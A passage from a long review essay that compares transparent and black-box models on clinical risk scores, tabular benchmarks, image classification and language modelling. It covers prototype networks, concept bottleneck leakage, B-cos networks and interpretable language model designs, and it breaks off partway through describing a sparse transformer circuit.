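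Struck and colleagues also worked out how long to monitor each patient. If the first hour of recording gives a score of 0, doctors can stop there, because only about 3% of such patients have a seizure within three days. The researchers recommend 12 hours of monitoring for a score of 1 and at least 24 hours for anything higher. In Duke University's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, Brandon Westover, a doctor who helped develop the score, credits it with catching seizures that would otherwise go untreated. That is his own account, but the validation study supports the score's accuracy.

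A neural network later did slightly better than the point score on the same task, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.83. But 97% of the patients each model rated low risk had no seizure, and the point score rated more patients low risk. The network's higher AUC would therefore have been of very little use to a hospital deciding whom to stop monitoring.

### Reviews of clinical prediction

Researchers may have published these two cases because they turned out well, so reviews that collect many studies are a useful check. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) searched medical papers from January 2016 to August 2017 and included 71 of the 927 it found. The median study had 1,250 patients and considered 19 inputs.

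Those papers contained 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. The reviewers judged 145 of them to be at low risk of bias, and in these the average difference was zero. Machine learning had an advantage only in the other 137, where it was ahead by 0.34 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.85.

This result is weaker evidence for transparent models than it sounds. At an AUC of 0.80, the margin of error around the estimated difference of zero would allow a gap of almost 3 points in either direction. Machine learning also includes transparent models. Classification trees appeared in the most studies, and a small tree is transparent, so comparing one with logistic regression doesn't test a transparent model against a black box.

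The review is also about seven years old, but later reviews have mostly repeated its findings. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (2022) found poor methods throughout the cancer literature, and cites a review of breast cancer survival in which machine learning brought negligible improvement. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* (2024) rated three of its 12 studies as high risk because the regression and the machine learning model used different inputs, so any gap between them might come from the inputs.

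*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) found similar results for models that predict when a stroke patient won't benefit from having a blood clot removed from the brain. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83, with scores from 0.78 to 0.87. Machine learning models averaged 0.81, with a wider range of 0.65 to 0.98. These averages combine studies of different patients, and the review mentions two studies in which machine learning did slightly better. The very high scores may partly reflect overfitting, since most of the machine learning models had small training sets and little outside testing.

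Individual studies still find that transparent models perform about as well as black-box models. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making* (2026), a study of adults being treated for HIV, logistic regression had the highest AUC, with random forests close behind.

### Broad benchmarks

A benchmark runs the same methods on many public datasets, including ones where they do badly. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen transparent methods on 216 datasets, counting a method twice if it handled both numerical and yes-or-no outcomes. Their results show how much performance depends on which transparent method an analyst picks. They included no black boxes, so the results don't show how much worse transparent models perform, if at all.

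For numerical outcomes, such as a price, the choice of method mattered a lot. The Explainable Boosting Machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, and plain linear models were among the worst. For yes-or-no outcomes, the Explainable Boosting Machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes did poorly, but the rest were too close to rank. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would win from features of the dataset, such as its size and the balance of outcomes, but this worked only for numerical outcomes. Reoffending is a yes-or-no outcome, so an analyst who wants to predict it has to compare several methods.

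*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares transparent models with black boxes in 386 tests from four benchmark collections. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The last column is the average across collections, weighted by number of tests.

| Model | CC-18 (69) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) | All |
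|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.5 |

The Explainable Boosting Machine was 1.1 points behind CatBoost on average. The two differed by only 0.1 points in two of the four collections, with each ahead in one, and by 2 points in TALENT. Logistic regression was 6.1 points behind CatBoost, a much larger gap than in the clinical reviews, which found ties. Transparent models again had more trouble with numerical outcomes. On 119 datasets with such outcomes, the typical error was 60% of the outcome's standard deviation for the Explainable Boosting Machine, 54% for CatBoost and 48% for TabICLv2.

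These averages hide large differences between tasks. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares logistic regression and single decision trees with XGBoost on seven well-known datasets, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.

| Task | Cases | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | Gap to the better simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
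| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| High or low income | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Rating of a car | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Type of forest | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

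XGBoost beat the transparent models in all seven of Elhadri and colleagues' comparisons, by under 2 points in only two of them. The gap was small on credit data, as in the FICO contest, and very large on gesture data. The comparisons did not include a modern additive model, which might have narrowed some of the gaps.

The number of cases doesn't explain the pattern. The forest data are by far the largest and have a big gap, but the gesture data have about as many cases as the bank data and a gap more than ten times as wide. Eisenberg and colleagues never trained on more than 1,600 cases, so their results also reveal little about the effect of dataset size.

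### Tabular foundation models

For years boosted trees were the strongest black-box models for tabular data, but tabular foundation models now do better. The best known is TabPFN, whose second version appeared in *Nature* in 2025. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes how these models work.

An ordinary model learns from one table, but TabPFN learned from millions of artificial ones. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. To make each table, a program generates a rule, uses it to produce rows with outcomes, and hides some of the outcomes. The network predicts the hidden outcomes, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. After enough tables, it has learned a general method for making predictions from examples.

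To use TabPFN, a hospital enters data on its past patients, their outcomes, and the new patient, and the network returns a prediction in one pass. Its weights don't change, and nobody has to fit or tune anything. The first version could take about 1,000 rows, the second 10,000, and TabPFN-2.5 can take 50,000. Another model, TabICL, can take up to 500,000.

Tabular foundation models have widened the gap between transparent and black-box models. In Eisenberg and colleagues' tests, the Explainable Boosting Machine was 3.5 points behind TabICLv2, about three times as far as it was behind CatBoost. The limit of 1,600 training cases probably helped TabICLv2, because such models do well on small tables. The difference again varied by collection, from 1.4 points in BeyondArena to 5.1 in TALENT. None of the comparisons on criminal records described earlier included a tabular foundation model, so their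 near-ties are with older black-box models.

### Transparent versions, and what a reader can follow

These networks are even harder to follow than boosted trees, because every prediction depends on the network's weights and the whole table of past cases. In 2026, two groups tried to make the last step readable.

Miftachov and colleagues replaced the final layer of TabICL with a weighted average of past outcomes. For example, if past patients with diabetes hold 70% of the total weight, the model predicts a 70% risk of diabetes for the new patient. On 55 datasets, their best version was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the full TabICL and about 70% for always guessing the more common outcome.

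A reader can see exactly which past cases counted and how much, but there may be too many to review. In the most accurate versions, the weight was spread as widely as if 29% of the training cases counted equally and the rest not at all, which would be 290 people in a table of 1,000. Using only the five most similar cases lowered accuracy to 81.3%. The reader also can't see why the network treats two people as similar. On one diabetes dataset, the five chosen cases were especially close to the new patient in blood glucose and body mass index. Both are known risk factors, so the choice was at least sensible.

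Eisenberg and colleagues' version, TICL³, gives each column a weight instead. It starts with one set of weights for everybody, fitted to the foundation model's predictions. For each new person, the foundation model finds the 400 most similar past cases, and a second set of weights corrects the first set's errors on those cases. Adding the two sets gives a simple weighted sum for that person. TICL³ averaged 83.4%, 1.1 points behind TabICLv2, and beat CatBoost in 266 of the 386 tests.

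A patient could therefore learn exactly how much blood pressure added to their score, but not why blood pressure has a different weight for the next patient. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that even a column with a weight of zero may have affected the prediction by influencing which past cases the model selected. On ten datasets, the shared weights alone were right 76.1% of the time, and adding the personal correction, which depends on this hidden selection, raised accuracy to 89.9%.

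Elhadri and colleagues' own model, XNNTab, has a similar limit. It describes the features inside a neural network with short rules, such as "unmarried and under 35", and adds them up. But an algorithm writes the rules after training, and they often cover only about half the cases that activate a feature. A forest prediction also uses 115 features on average. All three models give a reader more than an ordinary black box does, but none is as transparent as a rule list.

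### What separates a tie from a loss

Some transparent models are weaker because they can't fit curves. In Caruana and colleagues' results, replacing logistic regression with a model that fits curves raised the AUC by 1.1 points for pneumonia and 2.7 for readmission. Also modelling pairs of facts together added less than half a point in each case. If most patterns in medical records are like this, an additive model captures nearly all of them. It fails where the outcome depends on many facts in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) gives this as the main weakness of additive models. Linear models share this weakness. On the car ratings, logistic regression scored 0.358, while a decision tree, which can combine facts, scored 0.932.

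Noise limits how much a black box can gain over a simple model, as the theory predicts, but a poor score for one black box can mean either that the outcome is unpredictable or just that the problem is hard. XGBoost scored only 0.638 on hand gestures, lower than on credit risk. If noise were the reason, a simple model would be expected to tie with it, but the better one was 19 points behind.

More records help complex models only if the data contain complex patterns. The typical study in the 2019 review had eight outcome events for each input, too few to learn combinations reliably, so simple and complex models were likely to tie whatever the true pattern. In the readmission data, which had nearly 200,000 training patients, logistic regression fell 3.1 points behind boosting, compared with 0.6 for pneumonia, but the additive model kept up with boosting.

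The columns themselves may matter most. Seet and colleagues point out that the columns of a table can be swapped without losing information, whereas the pixels of an image can't, so a model that treats each column separately loses less on a table. Good columns also record the results of a lot of earlier work. Before anyone can add up a 2HELPS2B score, a specialist has to look at about an hour of recorded brain activity and recognise the spikes and repeating patterns. Several columns in the pneumonia data, such as "lung collapse", record what someone saw on a chest X-ray. The transparent model uses these expert readings as inputs, whereas a model given the raw recording or the X-ray would also have to interpret it.

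## Image analysis, where transparent models have mostly trailed

A model that starts from an image, instead of an expert's reading of it, has to work with pixels, and a single pixel means almost nothing. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, consists of 150,528 numbers, each giving the strength of red, green or blue at one point. A rule list could test whether the red value at the centre is above 0.6, but the result would change if a bird turned its head, and a high red value could come from a robin, a brick or a sunset. Rudin accepts that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense".

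A useful model therefore needs features that combine many pixels, such as edges, textures and beaks. Researchers used to design these by hand. In the bag-of-features method, they sorted small patches of a picture into a vocabulary of "visual words" and counted how often each occurred. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, report results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The right category was among the model's five best guesses for up to 75% of photographs, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, a deep network from 2014. Deep networks learn their own features from labelled images, but nobody can follow those features, which are spread over millions of weights.

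Shen uses tasks like this to argue that transparent models can be too weak to trust. He accepts that they are useful for predicting recidivism, but writes that they have not reached the best performance in many other important applications. He cites work on deep learning for microscope images in biology, but gives no figures for either kind of model. He also cites this work to warn that flaws in a published microscope model can spread to models that other researchers build from it. As a remedy, he proposes testing the models thoroughly on new images rather than making them readable.

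Rudin is more hopeful, arguing that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She proposes copying the way experts explain a picture to each other, by pointing at part of it and saying why it matters. She doesn't claim that this would let a person follow the whole computation. Several research groups have built models like this, but all of them still contain a deep network, so none is transparent in the way a rule list is.

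### Matching parts of a picture to examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced one of the best-known designs, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). Rudin is one of the authors. They tested it on a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, cropped to show mainly the bird. The model classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A deep network divides the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid and describes each of the 49 squares with a few hundred numbers.
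2. The model compares every square with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is the description of a patch from a real training photograph, such as the head of a particular sparrow.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the similarity of the best-matching square.
4. It multiplies these similarities by fixed weights and adds them up to give each species a total. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

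The similarity between a square and a prototype is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two descriptions and ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives only 0.7. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.4 against a prototype of its wing.

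"This Looks Like That" built ProtoPNet on six different networks and compared each version with the ordinary network trained on the same photographs. The table shows the percentage of birds each one identified correctly.

| Underlying network | Ordinary | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | −3.5 |
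| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet never lost more than 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and it beat two of the ordinary networks, but those two were the weakest. Someone free to choose any network would compare the best ordinary network, at 82.3%, with the best ProtoPNet, at 80.2%. Combining three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.4% of the best rival that used cropped photographs. But combining models usually helps ordinary networks too, and the combined model has 6,000 prototypes for a reader to examine. On uncropped photographs, three combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best rival.

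### When "similar" patches don't look similar

A person can check ProtoPNet's final sum and look at every patch that contributed to it. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, explains that researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable because it ends in a simple weighted sum, bases its decision only on the prototypes, and uses prototypes that reflect meaningful parts of the data. The last reason is doubtful because the deep network determines which descriptions are close together, and nothing guarantees that patches with close descriptions look alike to a person.

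Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that ProtoPNet can match image parts that don't look alike to people. They changed some colour values by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for anyone to notice, in photographs that the model had classified correctly. The model still classified the species correctly, but in one example it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received.

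They also trained ProtoPNet after saving the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, a form of compression that leaves faint marks. The similarity scores fell sharply when they tested the model on uncompressed photographs of those species, although the two versions look much the same to people. The model had relied partly on the compression marks, but the explanation showed only ordinary-looking patches of bird.

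The stomach example matters less in practice because carefully designed noise can mislead most neural networks. The compression test is more worrying. A hospital's scans of sick patients might come mostly from one machine and those of healthy patients from another, and a doctor looking at matched patches would not see that the model was responding to the machine. Hoffmann and colleagues found that some changes to training made the matches more robust but the model less accurate. They don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

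### Limiting what the network can compute

The information the model used may also come from outside the highlighted patch. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that in common networks, the description of each grid square can draw on most or all of the image. The description of a square over the bird's wing could therefore include information about the bird's head or the branch it is sitting on.

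Brendel and Bethge's BagNets rule this out by design. A BagNet runs a deep network separately on each small patch of the image, usually 33 by 33 pixels, and gives the patch a score for every category. It then averages each category's scores over all the patches. If an image had four patches that scored 8, 2, 1 and 1 for "flamingo", the average would be 3, and two-thirds of the evidence would come from the first patch. The average ignores how the patches fit together, so a picture of five loose wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

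Even so, the BagNet's five best guesses included the right category for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, 2.5 points below VGG-16. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%. The loss may be small because VGG-16 also depends heavily on local texture. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that preserved textures but not overall shapes, VGG-16 still scored 79.4%. Deeper and more accurate networks made more use of relations between distant parts of an image, so a model that ignores those relations probably loses more accuracy relative to those networks.

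A BagNet shows exactly how much each image patch contributed to its decision. The patch scores revealed, for example, that the network recognised a tench, a type of fish, partly by the fingers of the person holding it. But each patch contains 3,267 numbers, and how the network turns them into a score is as hard to follow as in any other deep network.

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, let the network use the whole image but change its arithmetic. A unit in an ordinary network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is the same as

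length of the weights × length of the inputs × cos(angle between them)

The cosine is 1 when the inputs have the same pattern as the weights, and 0 when the two are unrelated. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to the power B, keeping its sign. With B = 2, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.09, so the better match counts nine times as much as the poorer one instead of three times. The weights therefore have to resemble the patterns they detect to produce a strong output, which makes the weights easier for people to recognise.

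For any one image, the layers of a B-cos network reduce to a single set of weights multiplied by the pixels, so the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the score. Böhle and colleagues tested these contributions by arranging nine photographs in a grid and checking how much of the evidence for each category fell on the right photograph. The share was 90% for a B-cos version of ResNet-50 and 27% for the ordinary ResNet-50 with a popular post-hoc explanation method.

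The next table shows how often each network's first guess was right on ImageNet.

| Network | Training | Ordinary | B-cos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 76.1 | 75.9 | −0.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | standard | 77.6 | 75.6 | −2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | long | 80.9 | 79.5 | −1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | long | 82.3 | 80.2 | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | long | 82.5 | 77.5 | −5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | long | 84.1 | 79.7 | −4.4 |

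The gap was at most 2 points with standard training but reached 5 points for ConvNeXt, the most accurate family of ordinary networks in the table. Böhle and colleagues note that other researchers had carefully tuned the long training method for ConvNeXt, and they expect similar effort to improve B-cos networks. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) gives this some support. It describes converting already trained ordinary networks, which often made them more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch and took a fraction of the training compute. At least part of the gap therefore comes from how researchers train these networks rather than from the change in arithmetic.

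However, the weights of a B-cos network change from one image to the next, and only the full network determines how. Its maps show which pixels raised the score but not why. Rudin makes a similar objection to post-hoc heat maps, which can highlight almost the same pixels as evidence that a picture shows a husky and that it shows a flute. B-cos maps have the advantage of matching what the network computes.

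### Naming the attributes first

Doctors and birdwatchers usually explain a judgement by naming what they see, such as a bone spur or a curved beak. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a deep network to predict such named attributes, or concepts, and a smaller model to predict the label from those predictions alone. If the network wrongly predicts a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that entry, and the smaller model updates the final prediction. In their simulations, such corrections made the final predictions substantially more accurate.

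They tested the idea on the bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour, and on about 36,000 knee X-rays, using ten clinical features to predict a four-level grade of arthritis. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in the grade and the percentage of birds misidentified, so lower numbers are better.

| Model | Knee X-rays | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, two parts trained independently | 0.435 | 24.0% |
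| Bottleneck, second part trained on the first part's output | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network also trained to predict the attributes | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. One likely reason is that radiologists use these same ten features to assign the grade, so the features contain nearly everything the model needs. The birds' attributes leave out more, and even the best bottleneck model's error rate was 2.4 points higher than the ordinary network's. The gap grows to 3.7 points against the network in the last row, which is the fairest comparison because that network also learned from the attribute labels.

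The step from pixels to attributes is still opaque. That might be acceptable if each attribute measured what it is named for, because a radiologist could check the X-ray for a bone spur. The model would then be a readable calculation on checkable inputs, much like the 2HELPS2B seizure score. But this works only if the bottleneck passes no information beyond the named attributes.

### What the attribute scores really carry

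In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed with handwritten digits that other information does get through. Their model had to classify each digit as odd or even using only two attributes: whether it was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They then removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both attributes were now false for every image, so a model that used only their meaning could do no better than guess, but theirs was right 69% of the time.

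This happens because an attribute score is a probability rather than a yes or no. A 9 might score 0.10 for "is a 4" and a 0 might score 0.01, because a 9 looks more like a 4. The second part of the model can use that difference to identify the digit, which researchers call leakage. It happened even though Mahinpei and colleagues trained the first part without information about odd and even numbers.

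In another of their tests, the label depended on three independent facts, but the bottleneck contained only two. Someone who knew those two facts perfectly could reach an AUC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried information about the missing fact, and anyone who assumed each score measured only the fact it was named after would have misunderstood the prediction.

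Saralajew and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in the bird photographs, the most widely used test of these models. They trained several classifiers on the attributes that people had marked in each photograph, and the best identified only 37.5% of birds correctly, while published concept models score above 70%. That gap is too large to ignore, although the figures aren't strictly comparable. A single online worker marked each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and an image model may pick up shades of colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

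Part of the explanation is how Koh and colleagues prepared the labels. To remove noise, they gave every bird the attributes that most birds of its species had in the data. If most crows had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings, even in photographs where the wings were hidden. These labels agree with what people marked in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet Koh and colleagues' models matched the labels about 97% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can do this only by recognising the species and filling in its typical attributes. The model may therefore be inferring the beak from the species, although its explanation implies the reverse.

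Another test supported the same conclusion. When Saralajew and colleagues hid the part of the bird that an attribute describes, a popular variant called the concept embedding model barely changed its score for that attribute. This also casts doubt on corrections to the scores, although the audit did not test them directly. A birdwatcher who changes the "curved beak" score after looking at the beak may be changing a number that the model uses as evidence about the whole species.

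Newer models avoid the work of labelling by having a language model suggest the attributes. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that many of these models ignore the attributes altogether. They replaced sensible attributes with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and separately with terms from Roman law, and the models still scored above 85% on a version of ImageNet with 100 categories. The cause is simple algebra. These models calculate each attribute as a weighted sum of the image features, and then each category as a weighted sum of the attributes. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one:

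category scores = W₂ × (W₁ × image features) = (W₂W₁) × image features

If there are enough attributes, training can set W₂ to produce almost any combination required, whatever the attributes are called. Tapli and colleagues fix this by adding a non-linear step before the attributes, so that the choice of attributes affects accuracy.

Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed any of this. *Clarity* (2026) compares several kinds of concept model and finds that they can reach similar accuracy while differing widely in how well their attributes match what is in the image. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage, and proposes scores to measure the leakage.

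### What it costs to stop the leaks

If leakage accounts for much of these models' accuracy, then figures such as Koh and colleagues' 19.9% error understate the accuracy lost when a bottleneck works as described. Saralajew and colleagues estimated this loss by limiting the first part of the model to small image patches, as in a BagNet, so that it could no longer use the whole bird to judge the beak. The accuracy that a classifier could achieve from the attribute scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% achievable from the human labels. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds, about 40 points more than the restricted model. The experiments differ in other ways, so this gap is only a rough guide, but it is far larger than the few points that researchers usually report.

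Even the restricted model did not always use the right evidence. When Saralajew and colleagues trained it on species-level labels, it often relied on the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage, because lists of attributes are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to identify reptiles without an attribute for scales will either make mistakes or get the missing information some other way. On the bird photographs, models that allowed less leakage lost more accuracy as the list of attributes became shorter. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes judging a model by whether its predictions improve when a person supplies the correct attributes, and reports that leaky models can pass this test if trained for it.

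This is a good defence of the models as tools that people can correct, but it means accepting that the attributes don't fully account for the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leaks can't fully explain its predictions either if its list of attributes is incomplete. Such a model may indeed miss the real reason an animal is a reptile, but it would at least show everything its own prediction depended on. His argument also implies that a designer with an incomplete list has to accept either lower accuracy or hidden information.

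Researchers in 2026 still describe an accuracy gap, even for models that leak. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that concept models with automatically generated attributes tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. Tapli and colleagues list the gap among the field's main unsolved problems and write that it discourages people from using these models where accuracy is critical. They narrow it by training the concept model to imitate an ordinary classifier that uses the same image features.

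One recent design may avoid the leaks. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) tests for leakage by shuffling a model's attributes, which should reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. An earlier, widely used design that generates its own attributes leaked strongly, while the new one showed no sign of leakage. But the tests used small images from 10 or 100 categories, with complete attribute labels, which real image collections rarely have.

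## Language models, where the gap is widest

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, it predicts one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Besides image models, Shen cites language models, including GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion weights.

The best models are now far ahead of GPT-3. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how quickly the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow with their size (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). No transparent model does anything comparable, or even answers ordinary questions reliably.

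### Why a short model is unlikely to exist

Words interact far more than the facts in a criminal record do. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model that adds up one weight per word gives both the same score. Weights for pairs of neighbouring words would separate these two sentences. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples, and the relevant word may be several pages back.

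Decision trees have a similar problem, even in boosted models that add up hundreds of them, because each split in a tree tests a single feature. Seet and colleagues argue that this keeps trees from outperforming neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features, as in language.

A language model also has to store a vast number of facts. Suppose it must store a million unrelated facts, each ten words long. A full description of the model could hardly be much shorter than ten million words, or about 100 books, because the facts can't be worked out from one another. Simple models also fall behind here even though text is noisy. The next word is often unpredictable, since "she opened the" could continue with "door", "letter" or "window", but a model still has an enormous amount to learn about which words are likely.

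These arguments make a short transparent model unlikely, but size alone doesn't make a model opaque. People use encyclopaedias without reading them from cover to cover, because each question needs only a page or two. A huge model could be transparent in the same way if every prediction drew on a small part that a reader could look up.

### Counting word sequences

Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes close to this idea. They built it from 5 trillion tokens of text. To predict the next token, it finds the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the collection, and counts what came next:

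probability of a token = times the token followed that ending / times that ending occurs

If the last five words of a text occur 200 times in the text collection and "Paris" follows 180 times, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%. The model has no trained weights. Anyone with a copy of the collection can look up the 200 passages and check the count, so each prediction is fully transparent despite the model's size.

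On human-written text, infini-gram's top prediction was the actual next token 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a version that used only the previous four tokens. But ordinary text contains many stock phrases, names and quotations that are likely to appear in a large collection, while a new question usually has no long match. For "Anna had 17 apples and gave Ben 9, so now she has", the longest match might be "so now she has", and the prediction would then be based only on those four words.

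Liu and colleagues improved neural models' predictions of existing text by mixing in these counts. Their early tests suggested that mixing them in could make newly generated text worse, because the counts sometimes favoured an irrelevant word and the text after it then went wrong.

### Making the last step readable

Other researchers keep a neural network but make its final step simple enough to follow. In 2023, John Hewitt and colleagues introduced the Backpack model, which gives each word in its vocabulary 16 fixed lists of numbers called "sense vectors". Each sense vector raises or lowers the score of every possible next word by an amount that a reader can look up. For example, one sense vector for "science" might raise the score of "fiction", while another raises the score of "laboratory". The model multiplies each sense vector by a weight that depends on the context and adds up the results.

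A reader can see what each sense contributes to a prediction and can change it, for instance by reducing the weight of a sense that links "nurse" to female pronouns. But an ordinary transformer computes each sense's weight, so the reader can see that the "fiction" sense of "science" dominated a prediction but not why it did.

To measure how much performance such designs give up, researchers usually look at their loss, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token). A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30, so lower is better. The Backpack needed 170 million weights to match the loss of a version of GPT-2 with 124 million, or about 37% more. That is a modest increase, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and this was its smallest version, so the result is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

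In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Chung-En Sun and colleagues adapted the concept bottleneck used in the image models above to language models. Their first version classifies text. A language model suggests concepts that might matter, such as "weak plot" for film reviews. The network then scores each text on every concept, and a weighted sum of the scores determines the category. This version was about as accurate as black-box classifiers on several standard datasets.

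Sun and colleagues' second version generates text, and it is much less transparent. It has only a few named concepts, such as positive or negative sentiment or the topic of a news story, and these can't determine which word should come next. They therefore added a second set of units without names, and trained them so that information about the named concepts would stay in the bottleneck. A user can make the text more negative by turning up one named unit, but most of the information that determines the wording still passes through the unnamed units.

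Guide Labs has tried something similar on a larger scale with Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. According to the company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), users can trace any token back to the relevant input text, to understandable concepts and to the training data, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* attributes this to a "concept module" through which every prediction has to pass.

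Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that Steerling-8B was never explicitly trained to learn, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters. People have to work out afterwards what these concepts mean, and they may get it wrong. Guide Labs' software documentation also lists a small correction term, so the concepts alone don't exactly reproduce the network's internal state.

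A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. If every prediction really passes through the concept module, though, the concept scores must have some effect. The more serious worry is that a score may carry information its name doesn't suggest, as happened with the bird photographs. Even if every name is accurate, a network with billions of weights still determines which concepts are activated.

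Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports that it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Those models are similar in size to Steerling-8B and far weaker than the best black boxes. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs disputes the assumption that interpretability is a "tax" on performance. Both capability and interpretability improved with scale across training runs that spanned a thousandfold range of computing power. But ordinary models also improve with scale, so measuring any performance loss requires comparing the two kinds of model when they use the same resources.

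### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the inside of a network readable, not only its last step. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to thousands of others, and the same weight can take part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced most weights to zero during training, leaving only about one in 1,000 in their sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and then looked for the smallest set of units and connections that can perform a given task, called a circuit.

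One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, since Python accepts both single and double quotation marks. A person can follow the model's circuit for this from beginning to end:

1. At the opening mark, one unit detects that there is a quotation mark of either kind.
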